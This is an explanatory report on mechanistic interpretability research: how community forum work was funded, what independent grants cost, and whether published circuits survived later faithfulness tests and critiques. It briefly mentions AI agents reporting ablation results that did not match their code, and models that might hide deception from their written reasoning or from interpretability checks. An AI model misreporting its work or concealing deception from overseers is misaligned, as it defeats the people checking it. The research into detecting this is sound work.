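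Defenders of the forums say that public comments do the work of reviewers, and some examples support this. Rumbelow and Watkins wrote that a claim on OpenAI's website about the length of its token embeddings was "blatantly untrue". Readers cleared up the point in the comments, and the pair added a note to the post saying so. In the annual review of Conjecture's post, a reader described it as a reproduction of Anthropic's results. Sharkey pointed out that Conjecture's post had come first, and the reader apologised and rewrote the review.

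Commenters also ran experiments. Turner's team had spent about an hour trying and failing to find a vector that would make GPT-2-XL write in French. A reader built one for GPT-2 small by combining many sentences that began in English and ended in French, and shared the code. Turner tried it on the larger model and it worked to some extent, although neither model could write coherent French. He also noticed that the combined vector was so strong it probably overwrote most of what was already in the residual stream.

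Forum commenters and peer reviewers both missed the most serious weakness in the steering results, which was that a vector could push the model the wrong way on some questions. The commenters debated prior work and tried new vectors, but did not establish how often this happened. Tan and colleagues found that the version Rimsky's team published at ACL, a leading conference on language processing, had not studied how the effect varied between questions either. They discovered the problem by measuring each question separately.

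## Grants to individuals and the careers that followed

Several of the people behind these posts had no employer and lived on grants. The Long-Term Future Fund, a charitable fund for reducing catastrophic risks such as those from advanced AI, gave Turner's steering team $115,411 for five people's stipends, travel and office space. It gave two team members another $40,000 to turn their forum posts into academic papers with help from outside writers.

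*April 2023* (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes how the fund set stipends. Applicants proposed a budget. A fund manager estimated what each applicant would earn for similar work in industry in the same place, and compared the request with about 70% of that. The fund's chair and the director of its parent organisation then reviewed the amount. The fund hoped to save money and deter people who wanted an easy income, without asking good researchers to make a huge sacrifice. Applicants had to show some evidence of skill, but a remarkable application could be enough. Grantees found their own office and health insurance. Between January 2022 and April 2023, the fund paid about $12 million for 327 projects, on AI and other subjects.

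### Other funders

Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a much larger grant-maker, paid Nanda directly for independent interpretability work. It also supplied about 45% of the Long-Term Future Fund's money in 2022.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund mostly distributes money from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Several evaluators estimate how much good each extra dollar to each applicant would do, and an algorithm lets them take turns allocating the money. This favours projects that one evaluator is excited about over ones that everyone finds acceptable. In the second half of 2023, the Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) announced its awards together with those of Lightspeed Grants, a parallel programme that supported many individuals. Lightspeed Grants looked for projects with a chance of substantially changing humanity's future, and applicants in a hurry could ask for a quicker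 "venture grant".

Manifund gives experts, called regrantors, a budget to spend at their own discretion. They can approach promising people instead of waiting for applications, and Manifund advises them to "fund people, not projects".

The FTX Future Fund opened in February 2022 and lasted nine months. It funded research meant to improve humanity's long-term prospects, with money mainly from Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX.

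### Ten interpretability grants

| Person | Funder and date | Amount | Period | Stated purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neel Nanda | Open Philanthropy, date not given | $70,000 | Not given | Independent interpretability research |
| Logan Smith | Long-Term Future Fund, January 2022 | $40,000 | 6 months | Language-model tools for alignment research |
| Callum McDougall and two others | Long-Term Future Fund, May 2022 | $125,000 | Not given | How modularity arises in neural networks |
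| Hoagy Cunningham | Long-Term Future Fund, October 2022 | $20,000 | 6 months | Preventing hidden messages in interpretable representations |
| Joseph Bloom | Long-Term Future Fund, February 2023 | $50,000 | 6 months | Circuits in decision transformers |
| Jessica Rumbelow | Long-Term Future Fund, March 2023 | $195,000 | 1 year | Starting an interpretability organisation |
| Alex Turner | Long-Term Future Fund, April 2023 | $220,000 | 1 year | How training shapes a model's values, and interpretability of models that choose actions |
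| Arthur Conmy | Long-Term Future Fund, July 2023 | $52,000 | 6 months | Interpretability research with Nanda |
| Joseph Bloom | Manifund regrantors, July 2023 | $25,000 | 6 months | Independent AI safety research |
| Joseph Bloom | Lightspeed Grants, 2023 | $52,000 | 6 months | A study of trajectory models |

Bloom's career is the best documented. He studied computational biology and worked as a data scientist for two years before turning to AI safety and taking part in ARENA. His first grant was for work on decision transformers, which learn to choose actions from records of earlier behaviour. Thomas Larsen, the fund manager who assessed it, thought people generally did better work inside an organisation. He encouraged Bloom to apply for jobs, but thought Bloom would probably not get one because of the competition, and that funding him to work alone was a good alternative.

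Bloom described the results frankly in a progress report on Manifund. He and Jay Bailey studied a model that moves around a simple grid. After several failed attempts to find circuits, they identified and changed some of its internal representations of the grid. With Matthew Watkins, Bloom then found directions in a language model's token embeddings that represent the letters in a word. When they used these directions to delete a letter, the model predicted a later letter from the same word, an effect they had been unable to foresee.

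He did not feel he could claim the work had "moved the needle". Progress had been slow, and he had bet on language models being harder to interpret than they turned out to be. With his funders' agreement, he switched to sparse autoencoders, wrote a software library for training them and joined Nanda's MATS stream. According to Manifund, he now leads work on model transparency at the UK AI Security Institute.

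Smith and Cunningham also moved away from their stated purposes. A later grant paid Smith to study how a model's values form during training, and both men then worked on the 2023 sparse autoencoder paper. Stated purposes are therefore a poor guide to the work the grants funded, which gives some support to Manifund's advice about funding people.

Conmy kept closer to his plan. When he applied, he was investigating why the indirect object identification circuit has negative name mover heads, the question that led to the copy suppression study. In *Arthur Conmy*, the AI Risk Mitigation Fund cites his part in the original circuit paper and Nanda's record as a mentor as reasons for the grant. McDougall went on to run ARENA.

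Rumbelow received her grant after discovering the tokens that models could not repeat. She founded Leap Laboratories, a start-up that aimed to build interpretability tools for many kinds of model and sell them to pay for long-term research. Open Philanthropy also gave the company $230,000, according to Longterm Wiki's *Leap Labs*.

Nanda joined DeepMind in early 2023. A profile on the research group FAR.AI's website lists Bilal Chughtai at Google DeepMind as well. The Long-Term Future Fund's public list of grants to April 2023 does not name Chughtai, though some recipients were anonymous. He had entered research through MATS, which the fund gave $316,000 in June 2022.

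Turner's grant shows how much could depend on one fund manager's view of an applicant. Oliver Habryka, who evaluated it, strongly disagreed with most of Turner's research directions. But he thought the grants to Turner were probably among the fund's best in recent years, because Turner had found more in those directions than Habryka had believed possible.

Funders mostly publicise successes, so it is hard to find a named grantee who left the field. Zhang, Parikh and colleagues (2024) warn in *May 2023 to March 2024* that the grants they highlight are probably unrepresentative, and Manifund chose its examples for a fundraising appeal.

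### What a year of research cost

Six of the grants in the table were six-month stipends for individuals. They totaled $239,000, an average of about $40,000 each, so a year of research cost about $80,000. The yearly rate ranged from $40,000 for Cunningham to $104,000 for Conmy and for Bloom's last grant. These figures assume that everyone worked full time for the stated period and spent nothing on computing, and they exclude the time of fund managers and unpaid mentors.

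Habryka thought self-employed people needed 20% to 40% more than employees to cover costs such as insurance and payroll taxes. By that estimate, $80,000 was equivalent to a salary of about $57,000 to $67,000. The fund said that some of its grantees could earn more than $400,000 a year doing similar research at an AI laboratory, which is more than five times the average grant rate. Most newcomers could not have earned that much, and the fund evidently did not use that figure as a benchmark for them, since $80,000 is 70% of a salary of about $114,000.

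A laboratory also provides colleagues, management and far more computing power. Bloom estimated that training one sparse autoencoder on GPT-2 small took 12 hours at $3 an hour. A set of 12 would cost $432, before repeat runs with different settings or work on larger models. He thought his earlier computing budget of $10,000 a year might be too low by a factor of two to five. At $50,000 a year, computing would cost more than half as much as the researcher.

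### Living from one grant to the next

A researcher with six months of funding has to look for more before the work has had much time to succeed. Bloom received about 18 months of funding from three sources, while Smith received $40,000 every six months for two years. The Long-Term Future Fund's median response time was 29 days, and payment could also be slow after approval. Turner's $220,000 was still unpaid when the fund published its report in mid-2023.

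Most grants came without a supervisor. Nanda supervised Conmy, but Bloom spent months on a project before other researchers suggested that he change direction because his progress was slow. Habryka worried that high stipends could attract people who expected to "get away without a ton of legible progress".

The collapse of FTX then removed one of the main sources of money. *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried's charity FTX Future Fund have quit* (Reynolds, 2022) reports that the fund's staff resigned on 10 November 2022, the day before FTX filed for bankruptcy. They expected the fund to be unable to honour many of its grants and said they had "fundamental questions" about the legitimacy of the business behind it (Fortune, 2022). Prosecutors accused Bankman-Fried of stealing billions of dollars from customers, and ABI (2023), summarising a Reuters report, describes grantees trying to repay their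 grants before anyone could order them to.

The effects reached people who had never applied to FTX. With less money available for work of this kind, the Long-Term Future Fund raised its standard for grants at the end of 2022. By its own ratings, 28% of the grants it had made earlier that year would have failed the new standard. Applications rose from 69 a month in 2022 to 90 a month in early 2023. By July, the fund had about one month's spending in reserve and had put many grants that met its standard on hold. Its acceptance rate fell from 37% in the 16 months to April 2023 to 19% in the following 11 months.

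An applicant rejected by one funder could try another, but the funders' money and people overlapped. Bergal, the Long-Term Future Fund's chair, also worked for Open Philanthropy. Tallinn was the largest donor in both the Lightspeed and Survival and Flourishing rounds, which each recommended money for the Long-Term Future Fund. Manifund's regrantors included two Anthropic researchers and a former manager of the Long-Term Future Fund. Lawrence Chan, who had worked on the modular-addition paper and causal scrubbing, was a part-time guest manager at the Long-Term Future Fund.

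These connections helped funders judge unusual applicants, because someone involved often knew the applicant or their work. They also made it harder for people outside that circle to be considered fairly, and a loss of confidence among a few donors could affect nearly every funding source at once.

### Small grants as tests of talent

Funders accepted these problems partly because a small grant is a cheap way to find out whether someone can do research. At the average above, $400,000 buys ten six-month trials. If most recipients achieve little but one becomes a strong researcher, the money may still have been well spent. A grant can also let someone with no relevant degree or job produce work to show an employer. Bloom's first two grants paid for results he considered modest, but the second also paid for the start of the work he became known for.

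Manifund adds that its regrantors notice people whom full-time grant-makers would miss. It claims that the first $100,000 many people give out will do more good than the last $100,000 a professional gives out, because anyone eventually runs out of promising candidates they know.

In 2023, Manifund's regrantors gave $143,000 to the founders of Timaeus, a group that studies how structure develops inside networks during training. Richardson, in *Reviewing AI safety regranting*, credits this first funding with bringing the research forward by months, though he calls his opinions low-confidence. Timaeus later merged with another organisation, Resolution, and received a $160 million grant from Coefficient Giving. Manifund calculates that its early stake would now be worth $7.6 million, more than the $5.2 million it had budgeted for all its regrants. The figure is based on later fundraising as a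 measure of the research's value, so it mainly shows that Manifund picked a group that another funder later favoured.

The case for using grants as cheap tests of individual researchers also depends on funders ending support when a test goes badly. Figures on how often funders refused to renew a grant are hard to find.

### Did the grants train staff for AI companies?

Linchuan Zhang, a manager at the Long-Term Future Fund, believed that Anthropic had hired some of the independent researchers the fund had paid to study sparse autoencoders. Nanda and Chughtai joined Google DeepMind. One objection to these grants is that charitable money trained staff for rich companies that could have paid for the training themselves and that many donors thought were building something dangerous.

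Funders can answer that these people continued to do safety research, with better equipment and more colleagues. The Long-Term Future Fund also argued that lower stipends would push some grantees into private industry sooner. Some grantees went elsewhere, such as Bloom, who joined a government institute, and very few MATS alumni who answered the program's survey reported working on AI capabilities. These answers are reasonable for someone who joins a safety team, but they don't show that the grant was necessary, because a company might have hired the same person, or someone equally good, without it.

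These grants also raised the worry that interpretability research might speed up AI. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that better steering might make models more commercially useful, and say the fund's managers often found such cases difficult. Zhang guessed that they had been right to fund the steering papers. On AXRP, Nanda gave an example from his own work. Researchers had compared a new language model design to induction heads, and he thought the heads might have inspired it. He was unsure whether the design would matter, but the possibility concerned him.

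Zhang considered the work on sparse autoencoders, by both independent researchers and Anthropic, among the most meaningful advances in AI safety in 2023. A senior researcher who read a draft of his report strongly disagreed about the independent work, arguing that only Anthropic's study had enough evidence to justify others building on the method. Zhang found this plausible but not fully convincing, and said he lacked the expertise to settle it. If the critic is right, more of the value of these grants lies in the people they trained, and the objection about company staff matters more.

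### What individuals could apply for in 2025 and 2026

By early 2024, the Long-Term Future Fund had become stricter about funding mechanistic interpretability, a change it called mild to moderate, because it thought other funders and employers now supported the field better. In December 2023, the same team launched the AI Risk Mitigation Fund, which offers grants for technical research, policy and training programmes (*Reduce catastrophic risks from advanced AI*).

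Coefficient Giving accepts applications all year from people who want to move into work on catastrophic risks from AI or biology, and aims to reply within six weeks. *Career Development and Transition Funding* describes the programme as open to people at any career stage. In May 2026, Coefficient Giving began several weeks of assessing applications jointly with BlueDot Impact, but kept the final decision.

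Manifund's grants are usually smaller and faster. For 2025, Manifund gave each regrantor a budget of at least $100,000, mostly for grants of $5,000 to $50,000, and said it could pay within a week of a recommendation. Thirteen regrantors gave away $2 million that year. For 2026, Manifund sought $2 million to $5 million and asked regrantors employed at AI laboratories to contribute to their own budgets. Nanda, once a grantee, is now a regrantor. Manifund's page *Neel Nanda* lists recent payments of $5,400 and $15,000 for interpretability research, and $19,200 for a project in his MATS stream.

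## Have the results lasted?

Funders could defend these grants by pointing to the people they trained, but part of the case depends on the research itself. Other teams might replicate a result but find that the explanation leaves out much of the model's behaviour. Even a replicable and complete explanation might not help anyone make an AI system safer.

### Repeating the experiments

The basic observations have mostly held up. Later studies found name-mover heads in Pythia models of every size they searched, confirmed that Othello-GPT represents the board linearly, and showed that, without their induction heads, newer models lose much of their ability to continue artificial patterns. When later teams disagreed with the original researchers, as they did over networks that combine shuffles, they usually saw similar patterns but explained them differently.

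AI agents can now run such experiments themselves. *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, identifies reviewing and trusting the agents' results as the bottleneck in 2025. The speaker's system, MechEvalAgent, checks whether an agent followed its plan, whether its experiments give the same results when rerun, and whether its findings extend to new cases. In some cases, an agent reported an ablation study that did not match its code. Examples of agents rerunning the circuit experiments from 2022 to 2024 are hard to find.

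### Six circuits and three strict tests

In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) measured how close six published circuits came to an ideal. Four came from trained models. The other two came from transformers that researchers had compiled from short programs, so the right answer was known. The team ran three tests:

- **Equivalence.** Run the circuit alone on many inputs and count how often it scores higher than the full model. It should do so about half the time, give or take 10 percentage points.
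- **Independence.** Remove the circuit and run what is left. The remainder's scores should be statistically unrelated to the full model's.
- **Minimality.** Add a random path to the circuit, remove one of the new connections and record how much the score changes. Repeat this at least 1,000 times. Removing any of the circuit's own connections should change the score more than removing 90% of the added ones did.

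| Circuit | Origin | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two compiled circuits | Known programs | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Anthropic | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Docstring | MATS | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Indirect object | Redwood | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-than | REMIX | Fail | Fail | Fail |

A circuit passes the equivalence and independence tests if the data show no clear violation, and the team did not measure how often a flawed circuit would pass. Failing the equivalence test does not necessarily mean that a circuit performs much worse than the full model, because a circuit that did slightly worse on nearly every input would fail, however small the gap.

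The circuits did better on easier tests. The indirect object and greater-than circuits matched the full model's behaviour better than random circuits 90% of the model's size, and the induction and docstring circuits did better than random circuits 30% of its size. Shi and colleagues concluded that the published circuits fall short of the ideal but are far from random.

The team also found that it could remove about half of the greater-than circuit's connections, and about 20% of the indirect object circuit's, without any loss of faithfulness. Removing either circuit did more damage than removing the whole model, which makes no sense if damage measures importance. This happened when the team replaced the removed values with values from altered sentences, but not when it replaced them with zeros.

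### One circuit, many scores

Bilal Chughtai, by then an independent researcher, helped to study this sensitivity directly. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) list six choices that researchers make when they ablate part of a model. For example, researchers can replace whole heads or single connections, substitute averages or values from another text, and do this at every token or only at some. Seven earlier studies had each used a different combination.

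The indirect object circuit's score of 87% came from replacing each head's whole output with an average, except at the positions where the head is part of the circuit. Other reasonable ways of running the test gave scores above 100% or below 0%. Wang's team had defined the circuit as connections between heads at particular positions, so the closest test of their claim is to replace all the other connections. The median score on that test was well over 100%, so the circuit usually gave the right name a larger lead over the wrong one than the full model did.

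The score even depends on whether the averaging comes before or after the division. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two sentences are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 2. Wang's team averaged before dividing, which gives 2.5 / 2.5, or 100%. Scoring each sentence separately gives 75% and 200%, which average 137.5%. On the real sentences, separate scoring also raised the result, and a few individual scores reached tens of thousands of percent. A good average can therefore hide many sentences on which the circuit and the model behave differently.

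The docstring circuit was sensitive too, scoring badly when the team kept its heads active only at the positions named in the original description. Those heads probably matter at other positions as well. The study also covered a circuit from Nanda's later work with colleagues at Google DeepMind, in which a Pythia model recalls whether an athlete plays football, baseball or basketball. Guessing would be right 33% of the time, but the circuit scored 0% when the replacement values came from prompts about players of other sports, because those values carried a wrong answer. It did far better when the replacement values were averages. Miller and colleagues point out that this does not refute the original study, which aimed only to find where the recall happens.

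Their explanation is that the ablation partly defines the task. Replacing a component's output with its average over similar sentences preserves the information that a name should come next. Zeros remove that information, so a circuit tested with them must also include the components that make the model output a name. In the compiled networks, for example, three automated search methods had seemed to miss part of one circuit, but the missing connection mattered only under zero ablation, and the methods used replacement values from other inputs. All three perfectly recovered the circuit that is correct for those replacement values.

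### An interpretability illusion

Two MATS scholars, Aleksandar Makelov and Georg Lange, working with Nanda, found a different problem. Researchers had begun patching a single direction in a model's activations instead of a whole head or layer. Some used a method from Atticus Geiger's group that searches for the direction with the strongest effect. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that such a patch can change the answer through a route the model does not normally use.

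Their smallest example is a network that copies a number. From an input x, it computes three hidden values, (x, 0, x), multiplies them by 0, 2 and 1 respectively, and adds the results, so the output is x. The first hidden value doesn't affect the output. The second could affect it but is always zero.

Suppose a researcher runs the network on 1 and patches in values from a run on 5. Patching the third hidden value gives (1, 0, 5) and an output of 5, as expected. Patching along a direction that combines the first two values equally gives (3, 2, 1), and the output is also 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. This second patch uses the difference between the inputs in the first value, which doesn't affect the output, to change the second value, which is normally inactive. Someone who saw only the output would conclude that this direction carries the input.

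The team found the same effect in GPT-2 small on the indirect object task. They tried to make the model behave as if the two names had swapped places, and measured how much the logit difference fell. A fall of more than 100% means the wrong name had the higher logit on average.

| What they patched | Fall in logit difference | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| A whole MLP layer (layer 8) | −8% | 0.0% |
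| One direction inside that layer | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction, without the part that the layer's output ignores | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| One direction in the residual stream after the layer | 140.7% | 74.8% |

Patching the whole MLP layer slightly helped the model, yet one direction inside it seemed to account for nearly half the effect. Most of that apparent effect disappeared when the team removed the part of the direction that cannot influence the layer's output. Misleading results like this can easily arise in MLP layers, since at least three quarters of the dimensions inside this one have no effect on its output. The direction in the residual stream passed the same check. That result supports the claim by Wang's team that the model represents the position of the repeated name, and it narrows that signal to a single direction.

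In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and their Stanford colleagues (2024) object to the word "illusion" and say the effect reflects how networks spread information across many values. They also argue that the check rejects good explanations. In the copying network, the third hidden value carries the input. When they remove the part of its direction that doesn't affect the output, they calculate that patching what remains gives 1.8 instead of 5.

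The calculation in this example uses the remaining direction at its reduced length, whereas Makelov's patching formula requires a length of 1. Wu and colleagues expected rescaling to make the discrepancy worse, but it brings the output back to 5. The misleading direction also gives 5 when rescaled, because the network has only one output, so this toy example can't show whether the check works.

They also argue, more convincingly, that a search has found nothing if its patch flips only 4.2% of answers. Their own searches on another task had reached about 85%. Makelov and colleagues had defended their measure by arguing that several components often contribute to the same behaviour, so three that each shifted the logit difference by half would together reliably change the answer. Under either argument, a researcher who wants to know what a model normally does still needs more evidence than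 a successful patch along a direction that an optimiser chose for its effect.

### Did community work do worse than laboratory work?

Nobody seems to have measured whether the results of independent and community research have lasted. The tests by Shi's team come closest. Anthropic's circuit did best in them and the docstring circuit came second, but both are small circuits from toy models. The two circuits that failed every test come from GPT-2 small. Model size could therefore explain the ranking just as well as the origin of the research.

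Miller's team found that the result for the Google DeepMind circuit also depended heavily on the ablation method, so laboratory work had the same problem. A fair comparison of community and laboratory work would need several circuits from each, found in similar models and tested in the same way. Community researchers did much of the checking. Chughtai and William Saunders were independent when they worked on the faithfulness study, and Makelov and Lange were at MATS.

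### Casper's complaint that nobody could use it

Stephen Casper of MIT questioned the value of the research even when it was correct. In his *Engineer's Interpretability Sequence*, a series of forum posts from early 2023, he judged interpretability by what an engineer could do with it.

Casper first objected that researchers chose models and tasks that suited their methods, so their successes showed little about how well the methods would work elsewhere. Redwood's own staff had already raised this streetlight objection. Casper added that nobody needs deep learning for a problem people can solve with a simple program, and that explaining a network that solves it is of little practical interest.

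A reader of *Takeaways from the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges* defended toy problems as easy to attempt and good for isolating one difficulty at a time, and argued that researchers can discard methods that later fail to scale. Casper answered that reliance on toy problems was one reason the field had been unproductive. The reader's argument is good for a beginner choosing a project, but less so for a field that rarely moves on to harder problems.

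Casper also thought researchers were avoiding the hardest step, which is coming up with an explanation to test. In most studies a person did this by hand, and he wanted safety researchers to work only on automating it. Automated circuit searches have since taken over much of the patching, but they return a list of important connections, and a person usually still has to work out what those connections do.

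His last complaint was that circuit analysis had not produced tools that beat other methods on practical tasks. He thought other techniques could address even hidden deception, which supporters often gave as the reason for studying a model's internals. He later made an exception for a 2023 study of AlphaZero, a game-playing system, in which researchers extracted chess concepts and taught them to expert players.

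Christopher Potts of Stanford responds to this kind of scepticism in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*. He accepts that someone might reasonably work on improving models directly while waiting to see whether interpretability proves useful, but argues that they should still hope someone else works on interpretability.

### Two networks that Casper chose

To test his complaint about selection, Casper published two small trained networks in February 2023 and asked people to recover the secret rules he had used to label their training data. Nanda contributed to the prize money. Stefan Heimersheim, who had worked on the docstring circuit, took up both challenges with Marius Hobbhahn at an Alignment Jam. They needed about 24 working hours for each, and Heimersheim spent more days testing the results.

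The first network sorted images of handwritten digits into two classes, which Casper had defined by comparing every image with one picture of a 1. Images very close to that picture or very far from it went into one class, and those in between went into the other.

In *Solving the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges*, Heimersheim and Hobbhahn plotted the activity of the network's last 200 neurons in two dimensions, which produced a V. Casper's picture lay at the end of one arm and its negative along the other. They identified 48 neurons that detected the picture, 31 that detected its negative and 121 that did nothing. Their rule agreed with the network on 96.2% of images, about as often as the network agreed with Casper's labels. Causal scrubbing left 93% to 94% of the network's answers unchanged.

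Casper called this a clear win, although he had released the picture as a hint and later regretted doing so. One person used the picture to find the labelling rule by trying inputs, without examining the network's internals. Interpretability was therefore needed only to explain how the network applied the rule, not to find it.

The second network was a one-layer transformer that put pairs of numbers into two classes. Casper's rule was a complicated combination of square roots, powers and thresholds. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn found that the network barely used attention, since fixing every head's attention at its average left 92.9% of the answers unchanged. Its embeddings placed each pair along two directions in the residual stream, and the MLP layer checked whether both values were high enough. Under causal scrubbing, the network gave the right label for 94.1% of pairs, compared with 98.6%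 normally.

Heimersheim and Hobbhahn did not recover Casper's rule and argued that nobody could, because the network had mostly memorised its training examples. They did not count this as a failure, since they had wanted to know what the network was doing and did not expect the original rule to help them predict its behaviour any better. Casper agreed that it was no loss for mechanistic interpretability in general, and declared the challenge solved "with an asterisk". But he thought the result should discourage people from hoping to learn new things from a model by studying its internals. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn's standard, understanding what the network is doing, is more relevant to checking whether a model is safe.

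The solutions are evidence against the criticism that researchers could explain only networks they had picked, and they came sooner than Casper expected. Because both networks were tiny, the solutions give little evidence about whether larger networks can be explained. Casper also noted that nobody had explained why the transformer's mistakes clustered near the curved boundaries between the two classes.

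### Segerie's case against the theories of impact

In August 2023, Charbel-Raphaël Segerie's *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* rejected most of the ways interpretability was supposed to reduce the risk from AI. It describes an awkward moment after a talk, when someone asked what the point of the research was. Segerie had never seen anyone in industry use maps of the pixels that matter most to a model's output, and induction heads seemed to him to explain little more than how a model matches text patterns.

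Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, objected that nobody can foresee the uses of a scientific breakthrough, and compared the demand to asking for applications of electricity before anyone understood it. Segerie answered that this "proves too much", because the same argument would justify almost any research. Another reader thought Segerie had undersold induction heads, which are evidence that something like reasoning emerges inside a model.

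Segerie also doubted that looking for circuits and features would expose a deceptive model, and listed other ways to prevent or detect deception. A researcher he had quoted on the difficulty agreed that this approach was hard, but expected the alternatives to be harder. For instance, a model that reasons in writing could leave its deception out of the text. Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind defended the company's research as a bet on creating new abilities that other safety techniques could use.

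Segerie's strongest practical argument was that large numbers of junior researchers were going into interpretability while governance and coordination were neglected. Ngo agreed that newcomers probably gave interpretability too much weight, but blamed a shortage of convincing alternatives. Callum McDougall rejected Segerie's use of ARENA as an example. He said that its final projects were meant to teach engineering and teamwork, and that participants' opinions of mechanistic interpretability had moved in both directions.

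Ryan Greenblatt made the criticism more measurable in a comment on the post. He argued that explanations typically reproduced a model's performance so poorly that a far smaller model would do better, even though researchers had picked the easiest parts to explain. He would be much more hopeful if they could get reasonable results on randomly chosen parts, however much labour it took. In the later dialogue *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, the sceptical side still cautioned that a new field can be far from useful and become useful gradually, and found the first results from sparse autoencoders encouraging.

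Segerie later wrote that some of his claims had become incorrect. Sparse autoencoders and methods for steering a model's internal representations had made him more optimistic about progress, though he stood by his view of the field's priorities. Enthusiasm for sparse autoencoders has since declined, which weakens one of his reasons for optimism.

### The pragmatic turn and its critics

By 2025 some of the field's leading figures had become more sceptical. In May, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) argued in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* that years of effort had failed to give insight into how AI systems behave. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had just called for more of this research and hoped for an "MRI for AI" within five to ten years. Wiblin interviewed Nanda that July and introduced him as someone who now thought the most ambitious version of the field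 was probably dead.

In December 2025, Nanda's team at Google DeepMind set out its new approach in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. The team recommends that each project have a proxy task, a measurable problem that stands in for a safety goal. Researchers can still explore out of curiosity, but they should set a time limit and then use a proxy task to check whether they have learned something real. They should start with the simplest methods, such as prompting the model or reading its written reasoning, and develop new ones only when those fail. This approach answers Casper's main complaint by his own standard and makes circuit analysis one of many available methods.

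The new approach has drawn criticism from people who still want to understand networks. A commenter on the post argued that Newton and Darwin could not have said in advance what their discoveries would be good for, and would have done badly under a rule that research must pay off within ten years. The forum post *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues more specifically that pragmatists compare interpretability with methods that treat the model as a black box, which take less work. As a result, it argues, the projects that survive will be those that improve a score, whether or not anyone understands the model better afterwards.

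Leo Gao's *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* makes the fullest case for continuing. Gao still aims to understand neural networks completely, and argues that knowing the mechanism makes it much easier to tell what is really going on. He disputes that the ambitious programme has stalled, pointing to circuits that have become simpler and more rigorously faithful, including those from his own group's work on sparse circuits. This evidence is a better reply to Greenblatt than an appeal to unforeseen benefits, because other researchers could check it by putting the new circuits through the tests that Shi's and Miller's teams used on the old ones.
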